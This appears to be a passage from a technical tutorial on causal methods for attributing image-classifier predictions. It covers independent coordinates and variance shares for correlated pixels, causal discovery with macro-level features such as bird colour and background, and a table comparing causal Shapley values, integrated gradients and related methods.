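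For normally distributed features, the method works as follows. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ^(1/2) the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The independent coordinates are

$$Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(X - \mu)$$

and in our example the entries of Σ^(1/2) are 0.847 on the diagonal and 0.531 elsewhere. The output is therefore x₂ = 0.531z₁ + 0.847z₂. Squaring these weights gives the share of the variance that comes from each coordinate, 0.28 for z₁ and 0.72 for z₂. To return to the original features, the method divides each share in proportion to the squared entries of the same matrix. The unused pixel x₁ ends up with 0.40 and x₂ with 0.60. All of the variance now has an owner, but two fifths of it belongs to a pixel that the model never reads.

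It is tempting to think of z₁ and z₂ as the hidden causes, but many other pairs of coordinates are just as independent:

| Independent coordinates | Share of the variance of x₂ from the first | Share from the second |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂, the pair closest to the original pixels | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| The first pixel, and what it leaves unexplained in the second | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The sum and the difference of the pixels | 0.95 | 0.05 |

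Independent coordinates make it easier to divide credit, but they don't identify the causes, because nothing in the data favours one row over another. If the two pixels come from one shared cause plus separate noise in each, there are three hidden variables, and no pair of coordinates can reproduce them. In that case the shared cause accounts for 0.90 of the variance of x₂ and the pixel's own noise for 0.10, which doesn't match any of the three rows.

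### From pixels to wings and backgrounds

A correct causal graph of the pixels in a finished photograph has no arrows between them. Without arrows, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones, causal integrated gradients equal ordinary integrated gradients, and a network with linked inputs is an ordinary network. A causal graph is useful for photographs only if it includes larger things, such as the paint on a car or the wings of a bird.

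In 2020, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser proposed replacing pixels with macro-level features, which are larger units that can change as a whole, and looking for the ones that influence a classifier's output. Someone first has to record these features for every photograph. An algorithm then searches for a causal graph that fits the dependencies between the features and the classifier's predictions, while allowing for unmeasured common causes.

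A method that uses macro-level features has to allow for hidden confounders because a list of such features always leaves something out. The pixels contain everything the classifier receives, but a list with a bird's colour and shape omits the water behind it. If the bird's habitat affects both its colour and the background, and the classifier uses the background, then colour and prediction share a hidden cause. Habitat is a harmless common cause when the features are pixels, but it becomes a confounder when we replace them with macro-level features.

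A third feature can show whether a classifier uses a bird's colour or only the background. Suppose the bird's sex affects its colour but is unrelated to the background. If the classifier uses colour, its predictions will be related to sex. If it uses only the background, its predictions will be related to colour but not to sex, and the algorithm can infer that colour and prediction share a cause. Without such a feature, the algorithm does not decide between the two explanations.

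Sani and colleagues tested the method on simulated images of simple shapes, photographs of birds and chest X-rays. The simulation is the strongest test, because they knew which shapes determined the labels. With real photographs, the result depends on which features people chose to record. If the classifier relies on a feature that nobody recorded, the graph can show at most that a hidden cause exists, without identifying it.

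### Which question each method answers

The first three methods in the table below measure what the model's output depends on when a change in the world spreads to other features before the model runs. Michiels and colleagues warn that their scores are not meant for finding bugs in a model.

| Method | What someone must supply | Question | Use on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Ordered groups of features, with a label for each | What the output depends on, if changes spread as they do in the world | Possible, but the same as marginal Shapley values |
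| Network with linked inputs | A graph without hidden common causes, and a new network | The same, for the new network only | No arrows to add |
| Causal integrated gradients | The arrows between features | The same, with most credit for the earliest causes | Possible, but the same as integrated gradients |
| Actual causes | An equation for each on-off feature | What would have changed one particular decision | No. A digit of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10³⁷⁴ combinations of roles |
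| do-Shapley values | A graph that shows where hidden causes act | What causes the real outcome | Every pixel scores zero if pixels don't cause the label |
| Retraining with instrumental variables | A suitable instrument for the features | What causes the real outcome | Hardly, since a separate instrument for each pixel is unlikely to exist |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | Enough data to estimate how the features depend on each other | What information the data carry | Possible for small patches |
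| Causal discovery with macro-level features | A record of the larger features in every photograph | What the output depends on, in larger units | Designed for image classifiers, but gives no scores for pixels |
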